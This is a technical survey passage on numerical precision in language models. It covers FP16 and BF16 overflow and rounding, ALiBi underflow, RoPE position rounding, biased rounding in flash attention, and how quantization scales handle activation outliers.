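Both main designs are now in use: Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and gpt-oss uses a learned term. Gu's talk *Demystifying Attention Sink in LLMs and its Applications to Architecture Design* cites both models as examples of designs that take sinks into account, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) compares the two approaches. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* connects the gpt-oss design to the lab's earlier work on StreamingLLM.

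More recent models also use gating. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Tencent's Hy4, which has 770 billion parameters and combines a gate with sparse attention. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 has 69 layers with a recurrent state and 24 with gated attention over the full context. They note that its developers report benchmark scores at up to a million tokens but not the size of its sinks or activations, and that the measurements for gated attention stop at 128K. It is therefore untested whether gating still prevents sinks at a million tokens.

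## Overflow, underflow and rounding in 16-bit arithmetic

The largest activation in the attention-sink experiments described above was 38,470, more than half the largest number FP16 can store. A model that produces such values safely in BF16 may overflow in FP16. FP16 causes problems mostly because its range is narrow, whereas BF16 causes them mostly because it rounds values to two or three significant digits.

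### An overflow in a feed-forward block

Suppose the two numbers that a Llama feed-forward block multiplies in one channel are both 300 before SiLU, which leaves a value that large almost unchanged. Their product is 90,000, which FP16 stores as infinity. If the hardware multiplies in FP32, the infinity appears when it converts the product to FP16. It then spreads as follows:

1. The block's last matrix multiplies the infinity by one weight for each output channel. A positive weight gives plus infinity, a negative weight gives minus infinity, and a weight of exactly zero gives NaN.
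2. The block adds its output to the residual stream, where the infinite entries stay infinite.
3. The next RMSNorm divides each infinite entry by an infinite root mean square, which gives NaN.
4. The next attention block mixes the NaNs into the token's whole query, key and value. Every later token that computes a logit with this key gets NaN, and softmax then turns all of that token's weights into NaN.

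A NaN in one token can also spread to earlier tokens. The causal mask gives the later token an attention weight of zero, but some software still multiplies that zero by the token's value vector, and zero times NaN is NaN.

The same overflow produces a finite but wrong answer if the software clips the product to 65,504. The clipped product is 27% too small, and every later step runs normally. The output can also stay finite when the infinity is in a denominator, as in the earlier RMSNorm example.

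Some overflows are harmless. Software often computes SiLU as $x/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = -12$ the exponential is about 163,000, which overflows in FP16, so the result is zero. The correct value is about −0.00007, so the error rarely matters.

### Exponentials in FP16

In FP16, $e^x$ overflows once $x$ passes about 11.09, so modest logits can break a naive softmax. With logits of 12, 10 and 2, the first exponential becomes infinite. Dividing it by the infinite sum gives NaN, and the other two weights become zero. Standard implementations avoid this by subtracting the largest logit first. The logits become 0, −2 and −10, their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.000045, and the weights are correctly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004.

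Rounding can also make the sum inaccurate. If a program repeatedly adds 1 in FP16, the total stops growing at 2,048, because FP16 cannot represent 2,049 and the result rounds back down. In BF16, the total stops at 256. Implementations therefore usually keep the sum in FP32.

Subtracting the maximum logit does not prevent underflow. In FP16, an exponential becomes zero when its logit is more than about 17.3 below the maximum. The lost weight is below 0.00000003, which is usually negligible, but a program that then takes the logarithm of that zero gets minus infinity.

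The coremltools library converts models to run on Apple devices, whose Neural Engine computes in FP16. *Silent FP16 Overflow in coremltools*, a developer's post on Apple's developer forum, lists five operations that fail on the Neural Engine without a warning. One is softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, which should be almost equal to $x$ when $x$ is large, but it returned 0.0 for inputs above 10.4.

The range of FP16 does not fully explain this result, because $e^{10.4}$ is only about 33,000 and should not overflow, and a true overflow would make softplus infinite rather than zero. A zero is also harder to notice than an infinity, because softplus correctly returns values near zero for large negative inputs. Mish, a nonlinearity used in some versions of the YOLO object detector, contains softplus and has the same fault.

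Adding exponentials lowers the safe limit further. In the logarithm of a sum of 32 exponentials, the sum overflows when all the inputs exceed about 7.6, because 32 times $e^{7.63}$ is more than 65,504.

The post recommends rewriting each operation so that no exponent is positive. For softplus this gives

$$\max(x, 0) + \log\bigl(1 + e^{-|x|}\bigr)$$

At $x = 12$ the second term rounds to zero and the result is 12, as it should be. The developer submitted three fixes to Apple, which was still reviewing them when the post appeared.

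During training, underflow in FP16 mainly affects gradients. A gradient of $10^{-8}$ rounds to zero, so its weight does not change. Loss scaling, which Qiu and Yao trace to work on mixed-precision training from 2017, multiplies the loss by a constant before the gradients are computed. With a constant of 1,024, the same gradient becomes about $10^{-5}$, which FP16 can store. The software converts it to FP32 and divides it by 1,024 before updating the weight. If the constant is too large, other gradients overflow. BF16 has enough range to make loss scaling largely unnecessary, which is one reason most developers of large models now prefer it.

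### Underflow in ALiBi

Even in BF16, one way of encoding position is certain to cause underflow in a long enough context. Attention with linear biases (ALiBi), which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts a penalty from each attention logit in proportion to distance. For a key $d$ tokens back, the logit $s$ becomes

$$s - m_h d$$

where $m_h$ is a fixed slope for head $h$. Steep slopes make a head attend to nearby tokens, while flat slopes let it attend further back. BLOOM, Falcon-RW, MPT and Baichuan-13B all use ALiBi.

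Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, calculate where each head's weights become zero. Let $\tau$ be the exponent at which $e^{\tau}$ falls to the smallest positive number in the format, about −92.19 for BF16. A token with logit $\varepsilon$ before the penalty then underflows from the distance

$$\Delta_h(\varepsilon) = \left\lceil \frac{\varepsilon - \tau}{m_h} \right\rceil$$

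The distance at which a head's attention weight reaches zero is called the blindness distance. Because softmax subtracts the maximum, $\varepsilon$ is in practice measured relative to the highest logit. The steepest of BLOOM's 16 slopes is 0.71 and the flattest is 1/256. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the heads with these slopes reach zero at 131 and 23,601 tokens, respectively. Raising $\varepsilon$ by 10 adds only about 14 tokens to the first distance but 2,560 to the second.

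The paper's table gives 124 and 22,358 tokens for these two heads. Those figures correspond to an exponent of about −87.34, where the exponential becomes subnormal and starts to lose precision. It underflows to zero only at higher token counts, except on hardware that replaces subnormals with zero.

To see whether trained models behave this way, Schröder and colleagues ran BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT on 32,000 English documents of up to 8,192 tokens. All three models were trained with a window of 2,048 tokens. The measured share of zero weights closely followed the formula, which predicts 35.6% at position 2,048 for a layer with 16 heads. Perplexity rose slowly at first, then jumped at about 1.5 times the training window. It had no apparent relation to the share of zero weights, since many weights were already zero at lengths where the models worked well.

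Underflow should do little harm, because an attention weight becomes negligible long before it becomes zero. Replacing a weight of $10^{-40}$ with zero hardly changes the sum. In BLOOM's steepest head, the penalty at a distance of only 20 tokens already divides the weight by more than a million.

Schröder and colleagues tested this by training models with 148 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, with five random starts for each design. The table gives retrieval scores within the training window of 2,048 tokens and from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. A score of 1 means perfect accuracy at every distance. The passkey is hidden in repetitive filler text, and the single fact is hidden in an ordinary document.

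| Design | Passkey, within | Passkey, beyond | Single fact, within | Single fact, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Steep slopes, blind from 128–512 tokens | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Flat slopes, blind from 2,048–4,096 tokens | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Penalty clamped at −87 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Explicit slopes | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
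| Logarithmic distances | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Logarithmic distances and explicit slopes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| RoPE | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Clamping stops the penalty from causing underflow and leaves everything else unchanged, but it made no measurable difference. The flat slopes also avoid almost all underflow within the training window, but they did no better than the steep slopes at finding a single fact, and both did worse than the standard slopes.

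The successful design changes how fast the weights fall. It replaces the distance $d$ with $\log(d+1)$, so the penalty multiplies the weight by

$$e^{-m_h \log(d+1)} = (d+1)^{-m_h}$$

In the new design, the factor that scales each attention weight shrinks as a power of the distance between tokens instead of exponentially, so distant tokens can still influence the output. At a distance of 4,096 tokens, the standard head with the slowest decay divides a weight by about 9 million, while the slowest-decaying head in the new design divides it by about 4,900.

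Logarithmic distances need their own slopes. With the standard slopes, even the steepest head divides the attention weight of a token 4,096 tokens away by only a few hundred, so no head concentrates strongly on nearby text. Retrieval seems to need both heads that attend to nearby text and heads that attend to distant text. Disabling either the steepest head or the two flattest heads in every layer of the standard model reduced all its retrieval scores to zero.

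The combined design produced large but uneven gains, with a standard deviation of 0.24 around the score of 0.67. Adding a smooth cap on the logits raised the passkey score beyond the window to 0.98 but lowered the single-fact score to 0.58. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so they would not have revealed the difference in retrieval.

Schröder and colleagues suggest that underflow could still matter in training, because a weight of exactly zero passes back no gradient. The clamped models, which trained without those zeros, did no better. But this is a weak test, because a weight of $e^{-87}$ also passes back hardly any gradient.

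### Positions in BF16

BF16 can store every integer up to 256 exactly. Between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers, and between 4,096 and 8,192 its values are 32 apart. If software computes RoPE's rotation angles from positions in BF16, tokens at positions 4,100 and 4,110 get the same rotation because both positions round to 4,096. FP16 can store every integer up to 2,048 exactly, but a position above about 65,500 overflows to infinity, whose cosine is NaN.

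An extreme case of rounding occurred in diffusers, a library for running image generators. The image model Ideogram 4 numbers its image patches from 65,536 upwards to keep them apart from the text tokens. BF16 values of that size are 512 apart, so the first 256 positions after 65,536 all round back to it. The code converted the positions to FP32, but when users switched on PyTorch's autocast, which automatically runs selected operations at lower precision, the multiplication that produced the rotation angles still ran in BF16. Patches across the image received identical rotations, and the model produced a single flat colour.

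The repair, diffusers' *Fix Ideogram4MRoPE collapsing under torch.autocast (compute rotary in float32)*, switches autocast off for that one multiplication. It also adds the same protection to three other models and a test that fails if the fault returns. The transformers library for language models already had such a safeguard. A comment in code that Zucker (2024) committed to the library reads "Force float32 since bfloat16 loses precision on long contexts".

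Some rounding error remains even when the angles are correct. Flash attention takes its queries and keys in 16 bits, so the software rounds the rotated vectors to BF16 before multiplying them, which can change each entry by up to 0.4%. Suppose a logit of 5 is the sum of two products, 40 and −35. In the worst case, rounding changes each product by about 0.8% and raises the logit by almost 0.6, which multiplies the token's unnormalized weight by 1.8. Typical changes are smaller because most logits have many terms whose errors partly cancel.

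*When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this rounding affects RoPE. RoPE's logits depend only on the distance between tokens, so in exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every position doesn't change them. The paper compared LLaMA-2-7B's attention weights on 50 texts of 4,096 tokens before and after such a shift. The attention weights changed in BF16, but the effect disappeared in FP32. In BF16, the attention weights of a model with random parameters changed much less than those of the trained model.

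Most of the change came from the first token, and without it the shift barely changed the other tokens' weights. This fits the first token's role as an attention sink, since a small error in its logits moves more weight than the same error elsewhere. The average error in the first token's logits also grew as the texts lengthened from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

It is less certain whether this harms a model's answers. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 128K-token sequences that each contained several documents. Each token could attend only to its own document. In one version the positions ran continuously through the sequence, and in the other they restarted at each document. The two versions would give the same results in exact arithmetic.

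Restarting the positions raised the RULER score from 64.3 to 65.8 at 128K and from 70.9 to 73.3 at 64K. On a second dataset, with more long documents, the gains were 0.1 points or less. Each score averages five checkpoints from the end of a single training run, so variation between runs could explain these differences. Wang and colleagues describe their explanation, that RoPE partly encodes absolute position in BF16, as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

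The paper also proposes AnchorAttention, which keeps the documents separate but lets all of them attend to one shared first token at a fixed position. It scored 66.2 at 128K, compared with 62.8 for full attention, and cut training time by more than half. On LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 51.5, compared with 34.0 for full attention. But AnchorAttention also prevents tokens from attending to unrelated documents, so its gain over full attention does not measure the harm from rounding.

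Rounding also matters when software moves stored keys to new positions by rotating them again. *Leyline* (2026), which describes such a system, reports errors of about 1–3% per key entry when both the rotation and the storage use BF16, with little difference between small and large shifts. The system therefore computes the rotation in FP32, which removes the error from that step, but it still stores the result in BF16. The steady error per key is consistent with the growth that Wang and colleagues observed, because they measured whole logits, which also depend on the queries.

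In *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, Liu (2026) argues that limited precision also sets an upper limit on RoPE's base. A higher base slows the slowest pairs, until one more token changes their angle by less than the format can record. Liu concludes that this erases positional information and creates a hard barrier for contexts beyond a million tokens. The slowest pairs do lose these one-token changes, but the conclusion is too strong, because the fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens and raising the base barely slows them. The slow pairs only have to separate tokens that are far apart.

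### Biased rounding in flash attention

Rounding errors do the most damage when they all have the same sign. A thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, but they add up to 1,000 if the signs are all the same. Qiu and Yao traced a well-known training failure to same-sign rounding errors.

For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 models trained in BF16 with flash attention could run normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded. Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a context of 1,024 tokens. They then reused the training data order from a failed run in every later experiment and changed one part of the computation at a time.

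| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence at once, not in blocks | fails |
| Use flash attention only in the second layer | fails |
| Use standard attention in the second layer, flash attention elsewhere | stable |
| Compute the attention output in FP32 | stable |
| Compute the output in FP32 in only six heads | stable |
| Compute only the sum of weighted value vectors in FP32 | stable |

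The six heads had unusually large query matrices. Qiu and Yao measured each matrix's spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector, and found values between 4.1 and 6.3 in these heads and below 2.7 in the others.

The rounded output causes trouble when flash attention computes gradients. For each token $T$, the algorithm multiplies the attention output $O_T$ by its gradient $g_T$, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

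$$\delta_T = \sum_c O_{T,c}\, g_{T,c}$$

An equivalent formula uses the attention weights instead of the rounded output, and switching to it also made training stable. Let $e_T$ be the error in $\delta_T$ that comes from rounding. The resulting error in the gradient of the query matrix is

$$\nabla W_{\text{FP32}} - \nabla W_{\text{BF16}} = \alpha \sum_T e_T\, u_T x_T^{\top}$$

where $\alpha$ is the usual scaling factor for attention logits, $u_T$ is the average of the keys weighted by attention, and $x_T$ is the token's input vector. Each product $u_T x_T^{\top}$ is a matrix. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices looked much alike across tokens and training steps, so they treat them all as roughly one matrix $R$. The total error is then about $\alpha R \sum_T e_T$.

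In the hundred steps that Qiu and Yao examined before the failure, the running total of the errors $e_T$ rose steadily, whereas errors with random signs would have mostly cancelled. Each update therefore moved the weights a little further along $R$. The query matrix grew, activations grew with it, and eventually the loss exploded.

The constant sign comes from an interaction between softmax and BF16. After softmax subtracts the largest logit, the top token has an unnormalized weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the top, both have a weight of 1, and their value vectors enter the sum unscaled. In the channels that caused the failure, most of these values were negative.

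Adding two BF16 numbers of similar size and the same sign often gives a result exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. Under the standard rule, such ties round up about as often as down. But here the sum also contains many tiny contributions from other tokens, mostly negative, which push the total slightly below the halfway point, so the total always rounds to the more negative number.

In Qiu and Yao's example, the sum is about −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, with a midpoint of −4.703125. Without the tiny contributions, the sum would have been exactly at the midpoint and rounded to −4.6875. With them, it rounds to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. The gradients in these channels were also negative, and a negative error times a negative gradient makes $e_T$ positive.

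Weights below 1 usually don't cause this bias, because multiplying by them gives products with many nonzero digits, which round up and down about equally often. The proposed fix therefore keeps every unnormalized weight below 1. It does this by changing the constant that the software subtracts from the logits, which doesn't affect the result of softmax. When two or more logits tie for the maximum $r$, the software subtracts $\beta r$ if $r$ is positive, with $\beta$ between 2 and 8, and zero if $r$ is negative. For two logits of 3 and $\beta = 2$, it subtracts 6, and both weights become $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

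Subtracting a slightly larger fixed constant every time would not work, because the top weight would always be the same number, BF16 would always round it in the same direction, and the bias would return. Applying the fix to every row is unsafe. If a single logit is 100, doubling the constant leaves a weight of $e^{-100}$, which underflows to zero in BF16, and the software may then divide by zero. Tied logits of 100 would cause the same problem, so the fix relies on tied logits being moderate.

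With the fix, a small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and a medium-sized one trained stably for 100,000 steps. These results and the isolating experiments are strong evidence for the cause of this particular failure. Qiu and Yao saw the same behaviour on three types of chip, which makes a hardware fault unlikely. They did not test whether the mechanism causes failures in larger models or in FP8.

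Some of the conditions for this failure also occur in Llama-3.1-8B, where Qiu and Yao found tied maxima and similar-looking error matrices, though they do not predict that this model would fail. Attention sinks make tied maxima more likely because they attract high logits from many tokens. In the GPT-2 runs, the number of ties began to rise before the loss exploded, so counting them could give an early warning. Qiu and Yao suggest that gated attention stabilizes training partly by making the error matrices less alike, but they did not test this directly.

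## Quantization when values exceed the calibrated scale

The range of a 16-bit format is fixed, but 8-bit and 4-bit formats depend on a quantization scale that must fit the data. If the scale fits badly, the model loses information even though every stored number is valid.

### Scale, rounding and clipping

To quantize a value $x$, the software divides it by the scale $S$, rounds the result to the nearest level, and clips it to the range of available levels. Multiplying by $S$ gives the approximation that the model then uses:

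$$\hat{x} = S \cdot \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{round}(x/S),\, -q,\, q\bigr)$$

The largest INT8 value is 127, so a scale that covers magnitudes up to $M$ is $S = M/127$. Rounding changes values inside this range by at most $S/2$. A value $x$ outside the range is clipped to $\pm M$, so its error is $|x| - M$, which has no upper limit. Raising $M$ reduces clipping but makes the rounding coarser for every other value.

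Suppose most activations in a layer are below 10 and one is 1,000. The table shows what INT8 returns with two different scales.

| Original value | Scale set for 1,000 | Scale set for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 7.87 | 5.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Setting the scale for 1,000 puts the levels 7.87 apart, so every value below about 3.9 rounds to zero. Setting it for 10 preserves the ordinary values but reduces the outlier by 99%, clipping it to 10.

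FP8 handles outliers better because floating-point levels are closer together near zero. If the scale maps 1,000 to the top level of FP8's E4M3 format, only values below about 0.002 round to zero, and most others change by at most 6%. FP4 has only seven positive levels, so mapping 1,000 to its top level rounds everything below about 42 to zero.

Values that exceed the calibrated scale are a bigger problem for activations than for weights. *Activation Outliers Matter* (Rahman, Taghian Jazi and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator and a model that reads images and text, using several number formats. With 8 bits for both weights and activations, the training loss was 0.2% to 0.3% higher than in BF16. The gap grew to 0.7–0.8% when only the weights were reduced to 4 bits, and to about 7% when the activations were reduced as well.

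### When and where the scale is set

A static scale comes from sample data and then stays fixed. A dynamic scale comes from the values being quantized, so it always covers the largest one, but the software has to find that value first. Delayed scaling, a compromise for training, estimates the maximum from earlier training steps. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) explains that this method needs only one pass over the data.

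Trained models often run with static scales. For an FP8 cache of keys and values, vLLM can set every scale to 1.0, estimate the scales from one batch of random tokens at start-up, or, as its documentation recommends, calibrate them on a dataset. *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug*, a blog post by viplismism, works through an example in which the software sets the scale once. If the largest key in the first batch is 5, the code divides it by 200 to get a scale of 0.025. The largest value the cache can then return is 448 × 0.025, or 11.2, so later keys of 12, 15 and 20 all come back as 11.2.

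Dividing by 200 instead of 448 leaves room for values a little more than twice as large as those in the first batch. A scale that is ten times too large does much less harm in FP8, because all but the smallest values keep the same relative precision.

A scale can cover a whole tensor (an array of numbers such as a weight matrix), a channel, a token or a small block. In MXFP4, each block of 32 FP4 values shares one power-of-two scale. In NVFP4, each block of 16 shares an E4M3 scale. *FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues) compared block sizes and scale formats for training and got the best results with NVFP4.

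Smaller blocks limit the damage from an outlier to its nearest neighbours, but they do not prevent it. For MXFP4, the usual rule is

$$S = \frac{2^{\lfloor \log_2 \max_i |x_i| \rfloor}}{4}$$

where 4 is the largest power of two that FP4 can store. (Rahman and colleagues print the rule without the division, which would leave most of FP4's upper levels unused.) If the largest value in a block is 100, the scale is 16. The outlier becomes 96, and the other 31 values become zero if they are below 4. The rule can also clip a block's own maximum. A block that peaks at 7.9 has a scale of 1, so the 7.9 becomes 6.

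### Delayed scales and the HiF8 study

Delayed scaling clips values whenever a tensor's maximum exceeds its estimate. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this clipping in *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training*. They used HiF8, an 8-bit format that gives small numbers more mantissa bits than large ones. They continued training a pretrained 1-billion-parameter language model while quantizing most of its feed-forward blocks.

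The quantization scale maps the estimated maximum to 15 and clips anything larger. If the estimate is the previous step's maximum of 10 and a value is now 14, the 14 is decoded as 10. The gradient calculation ignores the clipping, so training gets no direct signal to correct the error.

The table gives the change in benchmark accuracy, in percentage points, compared with BF16 training at the same learning rate. ARC is a set of school science questions.

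| Estimate of the maximum | Learning rate | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous step | 0.0001 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Smoothed average | 0.0001 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Smoothed average, longer history | 0.0001 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Current step, no delay | 0.0001 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Largest of the last 64 steps | 0.0001 | +0.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Largest of the last 64 steps | 0.00001 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

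In the first four runs, the final training loss was only 0.14% to 0.24% above that of BF16. Cheng and colleagues argue that clipping is too rare to affect the average loss but gradually corrupts the activations that hold specific knowledge. To fix this, they take the largest value of the last 64 steps, train for 500 steps in BF16 before quantizing, and lower the learning rate tenfold.

The experiments do not establish that clipping caused the losses. Cheng and colleagues did not count clipped values, and the run without any delay, whose scale always covered the current maximum, lost the most on MMLU. At the higher learning rate, the 64-step rule did no better overall on ARC than the other rules. It scored slightly above BF16 on MMLU, but so did one of the smoothed averages. All the models scored between 26% and 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The differences are also small. A loss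 of 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge is about 14 of its 1,172 questions.

The lower learning rate had a much larger effect. It raised the unquantized model's MMLU score from 26.7% to 43.4%, which means the higher rate had been erasing the model's knowledge. Cheng and colleagues did not test the previous-step rule at the lower rate, so the 64-step rule's contribution is unknown. That rule is still a sensible precaution, but it covers only maxima that have already occurred, so a new record value is still clipped.

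### Outliers that appear late in training

A much longer experiment gives stronger evidence that outliers can make delayed scaling fail. *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2025) reports training Llama 2 7B in FP8 with delayed scales. The loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens of training that looked normal. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too soon to encounter the problem.

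The outliers came from the gated feed-forward block, known as SwiGLU. Each of its channels multiplies two linear functions of the input, $w_1 \cdot x$ and $w_2 \cdot x$, so the result is almost a square when the weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ are nearly parallel.

Fishman and colleagues show why training can align the two vectors. When SiLU acts almost as a straight line and training uses weight decay, the conditions for a minimum of the loss reduce to

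$$w_1 = A w_2, \qquad w_2 = A w_1$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix that depends on the training data. It follows that $w_1 = A^2 w_1$, from which they conclude that $w_1$ equals $w_2$ or $-w_2$. (The proof overlooks the case where $A$ has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues. The two vectors then need not be parallel.)

In the channel examined, the correlation between the two vectors rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, just as the FP8 loss began to deteriorate. In a control run that kept the SwiGLU output in BF16 and changed nothing else, training remained stable up to 2 trillion tokens. The failure therefore depended on quantizing that output to FP8.

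Fishman and colleagues' remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, gives each channel its own scale before quantization and undoes the scaling after the block's last matrix, so an outlier in one channel no longer determines the scale of the others. With this change, the FP8 model matched the BF16 model on standard benchmarks and trained 34% faster. Keeping the SwiGLU output in BF16 instead gave a 27% speed-up.

Other researchers change the architecture so that large values do not arise. *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly than a square, and reports competitive results in models with up to 124 billion parameters. *μnit Scaling* (2025) keeps weights, activations and gradients close to a standard size, so fixed scales are enough. Its models trained normally in FP8 at 13 billion parameters, where the standard design failed to converge.

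### Moving the scale into another matrix

For a finished model, engineers can often shrink an outlier by enlarging whatever multiplies it. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive factors, then

$$XW = (X D^{-1})(D W)$$

so dividing a channel of activations by 10 and multiplying the matching weights by 10 leaves the exact result unchanged. The software can do this once, before the model runs. Smooth-SwiGLU folds its channel scales into the weights of the feed-forward block in the same way, so they cost nothing at inference.

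Attention allows a similar exchange between keys and queries. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiFA4*, found one key channel in the first layer of Qwen3-8B that reached about 155 because a normalization gain was 34, about 12 times the average. The gain is a fixed weight, so the outlier appears for every token. They divide each key channel $c$ by a factor and multiply the query channel by the same factor, which for this model is

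$$\hat{s}_c = \sqrt{\frac{K_{\max,c}}{Q_{\max,c}}}$$

If a key channel reaches 160 and the query channel reaches 10, the factor is 4 and both then reach 40.

This exchange helps only if the queries can take on larger values. In two of the five models tested, the key outliers were large enough for it to help and clearly exceeded the queries. In the other three, the exchange was neutral or harmful, so the method skips it. Dong and colleagues fitted the thresholds for this decision to the same five models, so the rule may not work for other models.

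Their results also show that average accuracy can conceal changes in a model's answers. Direct 4-bit attention lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by only 1.12 points but changed 16.3% of its answers on MMLU. The full method, which includes two other corrections, reduced the accuracy loss to 0.70 points and the share of changed answers to 8.2%.

Rounding the attention weights to 4 bits reduced their sum in each of 3.6 million first-layer tiles (small blocks of the attention matrix), typically by 6.4%. The usual code divided by the original sum, which made the output too small. Another correction removes this error by dividing by the sum of the rounded weights.

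### Rotations

Rotation spreads an outlier over many channels. If $H$ is a rotation matrix, then $XW = (XH)(H^{\top}W)$, so rotating both factors leaves the exact product unchanged. Most methods use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude, because software can apply them quickly.

If one value in a block of 32 is 1,000 and the others are around 1 in size, rotation brings every entry close to 177 or −177, since 1,000 divided by the square root of 32 is 177. INT8 can then use steps of about 1.4 instead of 7.87. After the rotation is reversed, the typical error is about 0.4, so the ordinary values are roughly preserved. In FP4, however, every rotated entry rounds to the top level or its negative, and the ordinary values are lost again.

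In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined rotation with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that errors average out. They trained gpt-oss-20b from scratch with simulated FP4 arithmetic. In one set of runs, the loss was 3.438 with plain MXFP4, 3.390 with both techniques and about 3.37 in BF16.

In tests of single layers, clipping the outliers as well, with a limit based on each block's standard deviation, barely changed the signal-to-noise ratio of the weight gradients, which fell from 13.25 to 13.23 decibels. In full training, the same clipping raised the loss by 0.181, several times the remaining gap to BF16, while a milder, fixed form of clipping made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy in a single layer is an imperfect guide to training results.

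An outlier can also change its neighbours' quantized values by changing the block's scale. When the largest weight in a block grows from 7.9 to 8.1, the scale doubles from 1 to 2. A neighbouring weight of 0.6, which FP4 had stored as 0.5, is then stored as 1, although the weight itself has not changed. Wang and colleagues look for weights whose quantized values change much more than the weights themselves, and reset them to their current level. In their main run, this reduced the remaining gap to BF16 from 0.014 to 0.007.

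### Removing the mean

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, found that many of the largest activations in a small Qwen3 model came from an average shared by all tokens, rather than being isolated spikes. Late in training, this average accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical outlier in the deep layers. Its share was negligible early in training, so a short test would have missed this effect too.

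A channel mean far from zero makes extreme values much more common. In a normally distributed channel with standard deviation 1, the chance of a magnitude above 5 is about 0.00006% if the mean is 0 and about 16% if the mean is 4.

Cao and colleagues subtract the average $\mu$ of each channel and quantize it separately from the remainder $X_R$:

$$XW \approx \mathbf{1}\,\bigl(Q(\mu)\,Q(W)\bigr) + Q(X_R)\,Q(W)$$

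Here $Q$ is quantization and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds the same row to every token. If a channel's values lie between 98 and 102, the remainder lies between −2 and 2, so the scale can be about 50 times smaller.

The table shows how much higher the training loss was than with BF16. The larger model uses 1.5 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

| NVFP4 training method | 0.6 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
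|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.70% | 1.03% |
| Rotation | 2.05% | 1.10% |
| Mean removal | 1.19% | 0.81% |
| Both | 0.94% | not reported |

Mean removal helped both models, while rotation did not help the larger one. Mean removal also added only about 2% to the time per training step, compared with about 7% for rotation. The loss figures come from simulated FP4 on two models, so they do not show how the method works at larger scales. Mean removal made almost no difference to the quantization error of gradients, which have a weaker shared average.

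Subtracting the mean also cannot remove the massive activations described earlier, because only a few tokens have them. If one token in 2,000 has a value of 3,800 in some channel and the rest are near zero, the mean is only 1.9.

Rahman and colleagues instead keep the outliers and correct the quantization error. They quantize the difference between the original activation and its 4-bit version, then add this second 4-bit value to the calculation. This recovered much of the lost quality in both of their models, but each corrected block needs a second multiplication.

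### Long inputs

Quantized models are often accurate on short inputs but less accurate on long ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five quantization methods on five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, using about 9,700 examples. The tasks included retrieving information from texts of up to 128K tokens, answering questions about whole novels, and writing biographies and stories.

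On average, the two 8-bit methods lowered scores by 0.8 points or less, and the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The 6.9-point loss came from BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit method in some popular libraries. Retrieval losses grew with input length, and 4-bit losses were larger in other languages than in English.

Individual models can differ greatly from the averages. On a multilingual retrieval test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points when quantized with BNB-nf4, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 points with the same method. Model size and the number of bits are therefore not enough to predict the loss.

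All three 4-bit methods quantize only the weights and leave activations in 16 bits, so these results do not show activations exceeding a calibrated scale. Weights do not change with the input, so a longer text cannot push them out of range. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in RoPE may accumulate over long contexts, but they did not test this. Alternatively, small errors in the weights may reduce the lead of the relevant token's logit, which matters more when more tokens compete with it.

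### Quantized key-value caches

Keys and values are activations, so a new input can produce some that exceed the scale of a quantized cache. Errors can also build up as the model generates text, because each new token's keys and values depend on the quantized ones before it. This effect doesn't appear in tests that process a long text in one pass and quantize the cache only afterward.

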